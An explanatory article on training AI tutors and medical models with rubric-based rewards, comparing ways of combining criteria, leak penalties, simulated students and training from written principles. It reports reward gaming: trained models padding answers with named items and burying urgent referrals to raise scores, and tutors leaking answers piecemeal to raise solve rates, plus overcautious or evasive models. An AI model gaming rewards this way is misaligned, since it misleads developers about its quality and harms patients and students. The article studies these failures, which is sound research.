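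Here λ is the size of the penalty. It rises while the tutor's error rate is above 10% and falls while the rate is below 10%.

Reply A earns 7 points on the other criteria and B earns 4. While λ is below 3, training favours replies like A, so wrong diagnoses become more common and λ rises. Once λ passes 3, training favours B. If these were the only two replies, the tutor would end up giving A about one time in ten. A constraint therefore suits a standard expressed as a rate, but it does not protect the student who gets reply A.

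*MetaRubric* (2026) also changes its weights during training, without setting a limit. It shifts weight from the kinds of criteria the policy has mastered to those it keeps failing. Within each kind, "must-have" criteria still weigh more than "nice-to-have" ones. A tutor that always encourages students would soon gain little more from encouragement.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

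How much does the rule matter in practice? *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the criteria and the training algorithm fixed and changed how the verdicts were combined. The researchers used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on medical prompts from the rubric collection of Li and colleagues. They measured the results in two ways:

- *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each particular conversation, which is the figure that most studies report.
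- *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which played no part in training.

After training with a weighted sum, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

In reply to the test message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the referral should not be buried in long or indirect text. Across the medical test, the model's responses were about four times as long as before training.

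The language model that did the grading agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), so the fall is less likely to have come from grading errors. Two judges from different companies also compared responses without seeing any rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one chose the untrained model's response in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

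ProRubric, the researchers' alternative, has a model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It rewrites each group as a short description ending with a *failure clause*, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group. With ProRubric, the smaller model scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness.

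ProRubric beat the sum on both measures, but its appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper describes this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the case-specific requirements. That is partly fair, but a patient who needs to be told to go to hospital immediately would often be better off with the untrained model.

High scores in some groups of criteria can still make up for a serious failure in another. In one example, a prompt about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident came with 32 criteria, which ProRubric sorted into four groups. Recognising the emergency had a weight of 59, explaining the possible causes 118, describing the expected tests 36, and communicating clearly 20. A response that failed to send the patient for urgent care could still earn 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%. Explaining the causes counts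 twice as much as recognising the emergency because each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. The researchers acknowledge that the reward is still a sum across groups. Responses from the model trained with ProRubric also remained about three times as long as the untrained model's.

### Reading the incentive before training

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before they trained anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 100:

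| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, adding an item's name to the answer raised the score by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. A model that did both would score much higher. A developer could run the same test on a tutor's rubric in an afternoon, by adding an empty "Great effort!" to some replies and removing the diagnosis from others.

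A sum encourages this because the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, raising pᵢ by a small amount raises the expected reward by that amount times the criterion's share of the total weight. Adding a reminder to drink water takes a model far less skill than deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance, so if both criteria carry the same weight, the model can raise its reward more easily by adding the reminder.

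With conjunctive grouping, and assuming that the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the corresponding value is

value of raising pᵢ = (the group's share of the total weight) × (the product of the other probabilities in the group).

Suppose the tutor diagnoses the mistake in 30% of its replies, avoids leaking the answer in 80% and gives a next step in 90%. Under the sum, improvements in these are worth 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If the three instead form a group with 70% of the weight, improving diagnosis is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50, compared with about 0.19 for not leaking and 0.17 for the next step. Grouping therefore gives the largest reward for improving whichever of the three the tutor does least reliably.

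That pressure is useful only if the tutor sometimes succeeds. If it found the mistake in 1% of replies, it would complete the group in about seven replies per thousand. With eight replies per prompt, none would complete the group for about 94% of prompts, so training would rarely reinforce a correct diagnosis.

The formula probably also explains why deleting the key advice lowered the score so little, even with grouping. The untrained model's answers fail most of the case-specific requirements, so many groups were presumably already incomplete and earning no credit before the deletion.

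### Was it really the aggregation?

The researchers tested other explanations by changing one thing at a time. These are the results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs where the model was trained:

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
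| Sum with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the length limit, the obvious fix to try, made responses 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting didn't help either. This fits a result from Gunjal and colleagues, whose model scored slightly higher without importance labels (38.8%) than with them (37.2%).

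Grouping the original criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single holistic mark recovered slightly more. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well. The researchers therefore don't claim that a strict "all or nothing" rule is best. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

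Putting everything into a single group meant that about two-thirds of the sets of responses received identical rewards, so GRPO could learn nothing from those sets. It also lowered coverage.

The case against the sum is less clear-cut because the content of a rubric matters as well as the rule for combining its criteria. Adding one criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised the sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping achieved. With the same criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

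The other result comes from a model trained without a reward, by imitating responses that Li and colleagues had chosen for their high rubric scores. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model, and its overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. So rubric scores did this harm when a policy could keep searching for ways to raise their sum, but not when they were used only to select examples. Imitation did, however, lower the larger model's score on GPQA Diamond by 12 points.

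A penalty for drifting from the starting model also protected appropriateness, but with the sum it worked only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and still raised coverage to 30.5, while the sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. For a developer who cares about both measures, ProRubric with a moderate penalty looks better than ProRubric alone.

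### Why writing improved

The same study also trained models for science, general dialogue and writing, and scored them on four general criteria, such as whether a response dealt with the main request first and avoided padding. Training on a weighted sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric scored higher than the weighted sum in all four fields and came close to the untrained model in dialogue.

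Naming an item without discussing it raised scores by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no detectable effect in writing or science. Many of the science criteria require a derivation, so a model can't meet them just by naming the derivation. But every rubric also rewarded relevant material that nobody had asked for, and in science this seems to have been enough to make the answers worse. The researchers don't know why writing improved, though they suggest that a model may work new material into a story instead of adding it at the end.

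The judges sometimes liked the result even when scores on the four criteria fell. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model overall, even though it padded its answers more. Users may also want breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests surveys of the scientific literature, the sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric.

The study didn't include tutoring, but a tutoring rubric like the one above looks more like the medical rubrics than the scientific ones. A model can add encouragement, a recap and a question to almost any reply without identifying the student's mistake. A longer reply also has a drawback in teaching that it may not have in a literature survey, because the student has to read it.

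### When the total rises and one part falls

A total score can hide a decline even if no single criterion is critical. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorted the criteria for general chat into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As training raised the total score, the score for communication style stayed flat. Within that dimension, the score for conciseness fell steadily because the model listed redundant material to meet more of the other criteria.

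They trace this partly to how many criteria each dimension has. If a rubric has ten criteria about content and one about brevity, a sum gives content most of the influence, even if nobody intended that. Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), compares responses separately within each dimension. It subtracts the group's average from each dimension's score and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with the total score. The result is the response's standing in that dimension.

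FRDA averages these standings over the dimensions the rubric covers and rescales the result for GRPO, so a dimension with one criterion counts as much as a dimension with ten.

In the last third of training, the model trained with FRDA averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat test, while the model trained with the ordinary sum averaged 67.4. The FRDA model also did better on both science tests and slightly better on HealthBench. The total rubric score rose about equally fast under both rules, so FRDA didn't simply slow training. The final responses were about 13% shorter.

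Equal weights alone didn't produce this gain. When the researchers weighted the dimensions equally without converting scores to standings, the chat average fell to 64.8, below the ordinary sum's average. Without that conversion, a dimension whose scores vary widely dominates the average. Tian and colleagues similarly standardise each criterion before combining them, and assign credit to the part of the response that earned it. Together, these changes raised their average by only 0.3 points over a single summed reward.

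FRDA doesn't solve the problem of the two tutoring replies. Suppose diagnosis and not leaking form one dimension, and the other four criteria form a second. If the group contains only A and B, reply B wins the first dimension and A wins the second, so they tie. If the developer splits the second dimension into "keeping the student active" and "being supportive", A wins two dimensions to one. FRDA prevents a long list of criteria from dominating just because it is long, but the developer's choice of dimensions now affects the result as the weights did before. FRDA also lets a good result in one dimension make up for a bad one in another.

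No rule for combining criteria can restore something that the rubric left out. Xia and colleagues try to fill such gaps with an ordinary reward model, trained on people's overall preferences. Its score overlaps with the rubric, so adding it directly would count some qualities twice. Their second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), first removes the overlap:

extra signal = (preference score − the part that the rubric's dimensions predict) / the standard deviation of what remains.

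RSDC also removes overlap between the rubric's own dimensions, then averages all the signals with equal weight. Its average score on the chat test was 79.6, compared with 77.1 for the preference score alone and 78.1 for the preference and rubric scores combined without removing the overlap. The preference score alone beat the rubric alone by almost ten points, so on general chat the rubrics missed much of what the test measures.

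Filling the gap might make a tutor worse. Suppose raters like worked solutions. If the rubric has a dimension for not giving away the answer, RSDC would remove much of that preference as overlap. If the developer forgot to include that dimension, the preference would stay in the extra signal, and training would push the tutor towards giving answers away.

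## Training a tutor, and the trade-off it exposes

Besides using a reward, a developer can change how a tutor behaves by writing better instructions, having the model imitate tutoring conversations, or showing it pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. These methods take less computing than reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that uses a reward, but they usually don't take into account what a student does after the model's own replies.

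### Instructions and imitation

Prompting needs only a capable model and someone who can describe good tutoring. In 2024, Google's team found that most teaching was too nuanced to describe in a prompt, but newer models follow such prompts much better. Macina and colleagues tried several newer models on TutorMoments, a test that replays moments from real tutoring sessions with a simulated student. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 for pushing the student to reason rigorously. It scored 0.92 when the prompt stated the test's rubric. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 0.31 to only 0.60. These gains probably overstate how well prompting works, because the prompt told the models what the judge would look for.

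Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example conversations, and good ones are scarce. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar used two collections in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). MathDial has 2,861 conversations between human teachers and a language model playing the student. SocraTeach has about 35,000, but language models wrote both sides.

A model can pick up a tutor's manner from such conversations without the judgment. SocraticLM, an earlier tutor trained on SocraTeach, often asked general questions that had little to do with the student's error. GPT-5, used as a judge, found that fewer than 5% of the graded replies clearly identified the mistake. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that imitation teaches "the form of tutoring" but not how to weigh competing goals. Human examples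 also have faults. In roughly 29% of their moves, the human tutors in TutorMoments told students answers or solved the problem with them.

Imitation can also damage a model's existing abilities. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tutoring conversations that their judges had accepted. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86.8% to 79.5%. It also leaked answers slightly more often, but it got better at locating students' mistakes.

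### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference pairs give a developer more control, because each pair can isolate one fault. Petukhova and colleagues treated maths solutions containing errors as students' work and had GPT-5 write a good tutor's reply to each. GPT-4.1 then wrote worse versions of the replies, each with one quality damaged. For the fractions student, the good reply might ask whether 2/5 is bigger than 1/2, and a worse one might add that the answer is 5/6.

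The five qualities were factual accuracy, identifying the mistake, addressing the core misunderstanding, not revealing the answer, and clarity. The researchers produced 29,390 preference pairs and gave the clarity pairs half weight, because many of the supposedly unclear replies turned out to be harmless paraphrases. They trained models first by imitation, then with direct preference optimization on the pairs.

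The tutors still made many factual errors. GPT-5 judged 13.7% of the original 8-billion-parameter model's replies factually correct, compared with 59.7% after imitation and 60.1% after training on the pairs. The tutor often miscopied numbers from the problem or the student's work. Training on 20,000 more pairs, in which the worse reply contained altered numbers, raised the figure to 70.1%. But when the student had made a mistake, only 57.0% of the tutor's replies were correct, even though it had been given the right solution.

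Ten annotators, all students or professors in language technology, compared replies to 35 dialogues. They preferred the final tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, most often because GPT-5 revealed the answer. This is weak evidence that the small tutor was better, because there were so few dialogues. They preferred the final tutor to the version trained only by imitation in 35.3% of cases, though they could also call a tie.

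Pairs of single replies also leave out what the student does next. Adak and colleagues describe researchers who tried to deal with this by choosing pairs partly on a prediction of whether the student would get the next step right. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried pairs of whole conversations, one accepted by their judges and one rejected. The resulting tutor leaked the answer in 35.6% of conversations, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model. It learned from a fixed set of conversations, so it got no feedback on the ones it produced itself.

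### How the ETH Zurich tutor learned

Reinforcement learning provides that feedback. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, as the student. They chose 10,000 maths problems that the student model could solve between 1% and 60% of the time. Training on each problem went as follows:

1. The student model offers an attempted solution, or the tutor opens the conversation and asks for one. The program picks between these at random.
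2. The two models talk until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach 16 turns in total.
3. The student model answers the original problem several times with the conversation still in view. The share of right answers is the solve rate.
4. A judge model reads the whole conversation under two sets of instructions, one about leaking the answer and one about helpfulness. It gives two verdicts under each, and all four must accept the conversation.
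5. The program computes a reward for each of eight conversations about the problem, and GRPO makes the tutor's words in the better ones more likely.

The reward is

r = solve rate + (accept − 1) × λ,

where accept is 1 if every verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. An accepted conversation keeps its solve rate as its reward, and a rejected one loses λ points.

Suppose the tutor gives away the answer in one conversation, the judge rejects that conversation, and the student then solves the problem 90% of the time. In another, the tutor only gives hints, the judge accepts the conversation, and the student solves the problem 50% of the time. The rewards are 0.9 − λ and 0.5, so the first conversation earns more when λ is below 0.4. When λ is above 1, any accepted conversation earns more than any rejected one, because solve rates can differ by at most 1.

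A higher penalty also changes how training treats conversations that the judge accepts. Suppose there are four conversations about a problem, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

| Conversation | Solve rate | Weight in training at λ = 0.5 | Weight in training at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, helps a little | 0.3 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Accepted, helps a lot | 0.7 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
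| Rejected | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Rejected | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

With the smaller penalty, training discourages the weak but acceptable conversation even more than it discourages the leaks. With the larger one, training encourages that conversation because it scores so much higher than a rejected one. A tutor trained this way could become cautious without becoming much more useful.

### What each penalty bought

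Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family deciding whether each conversation leaked the solution. The teaching score comes from the small reward model in MathTutorBench, which played no part in the training:

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B model | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
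| Imitation | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| Pairs of conversations | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leakage. The reward had no term for giving answers away, but doing so was an easy way to raise the solve rate. Some tutors trained with a low penalty gave answers away in pieces, leaving the student to fill in fragments such as "2+3=?".

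Most of the reduction in leakage came with only a small loss in solve rate. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 cut leakage by 64 percentage points and lowered the solve rate by about 5. A further increase to 1.5 cut leakage by another 20 points but lowered the solve rate by nearly 10 more.

The results don't change smoothly as the penalty λ increases. The tutor trained with λ = 1.0 leaked more than the one with 0.75 and helped the student slightly less, while the tutor with 1.25 did better than the one with 1.0 on both measures. Some of these differences are probably chance, because the table has only one result per setting and the researchers acknowledge that training on simulated conversations can be unstable. The overall trade-off is clear, but the exact figures aren't reliable enough for choosing a penalty.

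They also tried a stricter reward that gives a rejected conversation a fixed penalty regardless of the solve rate. At λ = 1.0, leakage fell to 5.3%, but the solve rate rose by only 12.6 points, barely more than with the untrained model. When the tutor could write private notes before each reply, the solve rate rose by 20.5 points and leakage was 6.9%.

Reinforcement learning preserved the tutor's own maths ability better than imitation did, though not completely. The strict version lost only 0.7 points on GSM8K. But on MathTutorBench's problem-solving task, the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 fell from 87% to 79%, close to the imitation-trained tutor's 77%. The reward had no separate criterion for factual accuracy. When Petukhova and colleagues later tested the published ETH tutor on single replies, GPT-5 rated only 39.8% of them factually correct.

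### The best teaching score and the smallest gain

LearnLM 2.0 Flash had the highest teaching score in the table and almost never gave away the answer. But the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points, less than half the gain with the untrained 7B model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid giving answers so strictly that it fails students who need more direct help. A tutor in Google's evaluation similarly found an earlier LearnLM "too reticent".

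The test may also explain much of the result. The student model answered the same problem it had just discussed and could still read the conversation, so it could copy anything the tutor wrote out. A tutor's question helped only if the student model worked out the answer during the conversation, and the researchers had deliberately chosen problems that were hard for it. Sixteen turns may also have been too few for a patient tutor to finish.

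The teaching score is also open to doubt. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same MathTutorBench reward model's judgments with those of experienced teachers on 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues. They matched 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance. The model was built to score single replies, so whole dialogues are a hard test for it, but LearnLM's 6.8 may partly reflect a style that this reward model scores highly.

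So the low solve rate could mean that LearnLM taught badly, or that it taught in a way this test couldn't detect. A test that made copying useless would help tell which.

### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the ETH tutor, built such a test for EDUARDO, a new training method. After the conversation, the student gets a different problem that can be solved the same way. If the tutor helped with 1/2 + 1/3, the student might get 1/4 + 2/5. The test also replaces the tutor's messages with a placeholder, so the student can reread only its own.

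The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before).

If the student could solve the new problem 40% of the time before the conversation and 55% afterwards, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. For the gain to count, everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not hand over the solution or leave only a trivial step. A conversation that fails either condition gets a fixed penalty.

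The new test did not stop leaks by itself, even though the tutor's answer was no longer there to copy. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without the two conditions handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the full method. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the conditions and 0.25 with the full method. Handing over the solution no longer raised the student's score, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The researchers ran each version only once, at one model size.

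The gain was a poor way to compare tutors. All the competent ones scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that gave the solution away in 83% and 93% of conversations still scored about 0.13. The student seems to have improved partly through its own attempts.

One of those two was the published ETH tutor, with 83% leakage, and the other was the model it started from. Both leaked far more than in the 2025 study, where the starting model leaked in 29.3% of conversations. The new test used different problems, longer conversations and a stronger judge, and it counted leaving the student only a trivial step as a leak. Still, the ETH tutor's earlier improvement may have come mostly from avoiding obvious leaks.

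The trade-off also looks less severe with stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of conversations, and its student gained 0.41 on the original problem with the tutor's words hidden, compared with 0.22 for the ETH tutor's student. So a tutor can help a simulated student without giving away the solution, and part of the trade-off in the 2025 table was probably due to the limits of a small tutor.

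EDUARDO changed the tutor's habits in ways the reward didn't specify. In the 27-billion-parameter version, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and encouragement stayed at about 2%. The increases make sense because the student could keep only the reasoning it had written itself. But the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently. A good teacher gradually withdraws help over many problems, and a reward that covers one problem doesn't measure that.

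### What PEARL adds

PEARL scores a conversation on eight dimensions instead of combining a solve rate with one yes-or-no verdict. The dimensions are accuracy, avoiding leaks, completeness, managing cognitive load, guiding by questions, encouraging students to think about their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. Several match Google's five principles. A judge model scores each conversation against several criteria per dimension. It has access to the simulated student's state, so it can check whether the help suited that student.

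Scoring starts with a completion gate, which sets every criterion to zero if the tutoring is unfinished, so a tutor can't earn points for warmth while leaving the student stuck. The program then averages the criteria within each dimension and rounds to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that tiny differences don't affect training. Finally, it compares conversations on each dimension separately and averages their standings across dimensions, much as FRDA does for general chat.

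Chang and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning on the plain average raised the overall score from 81.5 to 88.6, even though the score for avoiding leaks, which matters most in a tutor, fell slightly from 75.9 to 74.1. Comparing the dimensions separately raised the score for avoiding leaks to 84.7.

The conversations also became much longer, growing from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. More rounds give the tutor more chances to ask questions and show support, and nothing in the reward discouraged them. The researchers added a penalty for length:

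score = bottom of the band + (rounded score − bottom of the band) × γ^(extra turns).

Here γ is a number no greater than 1, and the extra turns are those beyond the shortest completed conversation in the group. A score of 0.7 represents the band from 0.6 to 0.8. If γ were 0.9, five extra turns would reduce the 0.7 to about 0.66. The score would never fall below 0.6, however long the conversation became, so it would still rank above a short conversation's score of 0.5. With this penalty, conversations averaged 6.9 rounds. The score for guiding by questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6, but the overall score rose slightly.

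Those scores came from PEARL's own judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took no part in the training, gave a similar picture:

| Tutor | Average score | Avoiding leaks | Thinking about thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30B model | 69.1 | 41.1 | 37.0 |
| PEARL | 84.2 | 76.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.4 | 80.4 | 57.8 |

In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred PEARL to the original model in 64% of cases and preferred the original in 31%. They preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL by 52% to 38%, although the two had nearly equal average scores and PEARL leaked much less. The teachers evidently valued something that was missing from the eight dimensions or had too little weight in them.

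PEARL's reward does not measure what the student can do after the conversation. This avoids the copying problem in the ETH study, but the tutor then learns from a judge's assessment of its teaching rather than from the student's results. The simulated student still affects training, because its replies determine which situations the tutor practises.

PEARL builds that student in stages. A model lists the pieces of knowledge that a problem requires and which of them depend on others. The simulator tracks how well the student has mastered each piece. It also gives the student a profile of activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. It selects the student's next action, such as trying a step, asking for help or going off topic, before it writes each reply. A developer can therefore create a student who knows the method but gives up easily, or one who tries hard but lacks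 a basic idea.

### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested this on nearly 2,000 real conversations between tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, a maths platform. They showed a model the conversation up to a tutor's message, had it write the student's next reply, and compared that with the student's actual reply. One version used a student prompt adapted from the ETH study, but with GPT-4.1 instead of the much smaller Llama model.

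When the real student had made an error, this version made the same error about 2% of the time, and it answered correctly too often. Prompted models also wrote too much and too neatly. When a tutor asked a student to enter their answer if they were happy with it, the student wrote "yes", while a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

Models trained on real students' replies came closer to real students in what they did and how they wrote, but they reproduced the student's exact error only 5% to 8% of the time. Even a prompted model that had read a summary of the student's behaviour in the same conversation did so only 19% of the time. Three evaluators with experience in teaching or tutoring maths found the same pattern. Matching an exact error is a strict test, since even the same student might make a different error on another day, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator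 would score.

A tutor trained with a simulated student gets little practice in dealing with mistakes the student rarely makes, such as adding fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms. Macina and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a small language model as the student and not asking it to act confused, so its errors are real. But those errors may have little in common with a ten-year-old's. The researchers note that language models lack a child's working memory, feelings and misconceptions.

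PEARL's simulator did somewhat better on a different test. Experts saw replies to 1,000 moments from Eedi conversations and judged whether each came from a real student. They were right 61.8% of the time with PEARL's simulator, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% with two older simulators, and guessing would give 50%. PEARL's tutor improved by 11 to 15 points whichever of the three simulators played the student. That makes it less likely that the tutor had only learned the quirks of one simulator, but all three are language models and may share the same faults.

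Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, separate two abilities that a simulated student needs. It should respond as a particular student would, and it should change its answer after guidance. They trained simulators on real records of 60 learners in chess, English writing and maths. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time and switched to the right move after guidance 91% of the time. GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student, scored 23% and 72%.

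The second figure measures how often the simulators reach the correct answer, not whether they learn as people do. A simulated student that took every hint would score 100% despite being unlike a real student. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so there is no record of how the real learner would have reacted to it.

Yang and colleagues then trained the same chess tutor with different rewards and had competitive players rate its explanations:

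| Reward | Explanations without a misleading error |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% |
| Progress of a student played by GPT-5.4 | 71.6% |
| Progress of a StudentSim student, plus two extra checks | 90.5% |

The first two results differ by only three ratings out of 74, so they don't show that training against GPT-5.4 made the tutor less accurate. The third is clearly better, but one of its extra checks penalised explanations that misdescribed the board, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a more realistic student from the benefit of checking the facts.

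Training a tutor on simulated students is still much easier than finding out what people learn from it. Of the 88 studies in a survey by Adak and colleagues, 15 trained a tutor, 14 used simulated students, and 10 measured learning in people. Adak and colleagues also warn that a simulator and a judge can share the same biases, so each appears to confirm the other.

For training, the most important feature of a simulated student is how it reacts to different kinds of help. If real students learn more from a question but the simulated student does better with a hint, a reward like the ETH one will train the tutor to give hints, even if the simulated student sounds natural. The Eedi comparisons can't reveal this mismatch, because each real student received only one version of the tutor's message. To detect it, researchers would have to give real and simulated students the same two kinds of help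 and see whether both groups did better with the same one.

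## Training from written principles instead of scores

At some settings of its leak penalty, the ETH tutor could earn the same reward for a conversation of good hints as for one that leaked the answer. The tutor can't learn from that number what was good about the first conversation or wrong with the second. People state a standard in words before anyone turns it into a number, and language models can read, so a developer can have the model work directly from the written standard for at least part of its training.

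### Critique, revise, compare

The best-known early attempt came from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless using roughly ten written principles, which they called a constitution, and no human labels identifying harmful answers. The first stage worked like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
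2. The researchers ask the model to identify what is harmful in its own answer.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harm.
4. They repeat the last two steps with principles drawn at random, then train a model to imitate the final versions.

A developer could do the same with a principle about teaching. If the model first gives the fractions student the full worked solution, the developer could ask it which parts the student could do herself. The model might identify the common denominator and the final sum, whereas a low score would indicate only that something was wrong. The developer could then ask the model to rewrite the reply, and it might produce the question about 2/5 and 1/2.

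In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI system picked the one that better fit a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning to raise the original model's score. This stage therefore used a single score again, which now covered both harmlessness and helpfulness.

A reward model trained on an AI judge's choices, like one trained on people's choices, learns which answer won but not why. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which looks for ways to learn principles from people's reasons, points out that one recorded preference can rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. If the AI judge picks the question about 2/5 because it leaves the sum to the student, the reward model may learn only to favor short replies or replies that end in a question mark.

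Even so, crowdworkers found the assistant trained from written principles less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. It was also less evasive than Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had learned to dodge difficult questions because crowdworkers rewarded it for doing so. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, since the researchers had told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

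Ten written principles are also easier for anyone to read than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise, and a developer can change a principle without collecting new human judgments. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a wider group of people should develop future ones and adapt them to where a model would work.

### Teaching the model the text

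Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training data but doesn't teach the model their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that does. The method relies on a reasoning model, which writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and has the model reason about the policy and answer. It then filters the results, deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. The reasoning still refers to the policy, which the model can no longer see, so the model has to learn the policy to reproduce the reasoning. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, which still uses scores, but they come from a reward model that can read the policy.

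In one example, a user sent a coded message asking how to take untraceable payments for a pornography site. OpenAI's o1 model decoded it, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused. o1 also did better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 could reason before answering and GPT-4o couldn't.

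A tutoring policy could tell the model to withhold answers unless a student is stuck, an exception that makes withholding hard to score. The model would learn to notice when a student has tried three times and the hints have failed, and to conclude that it may then show her a step.

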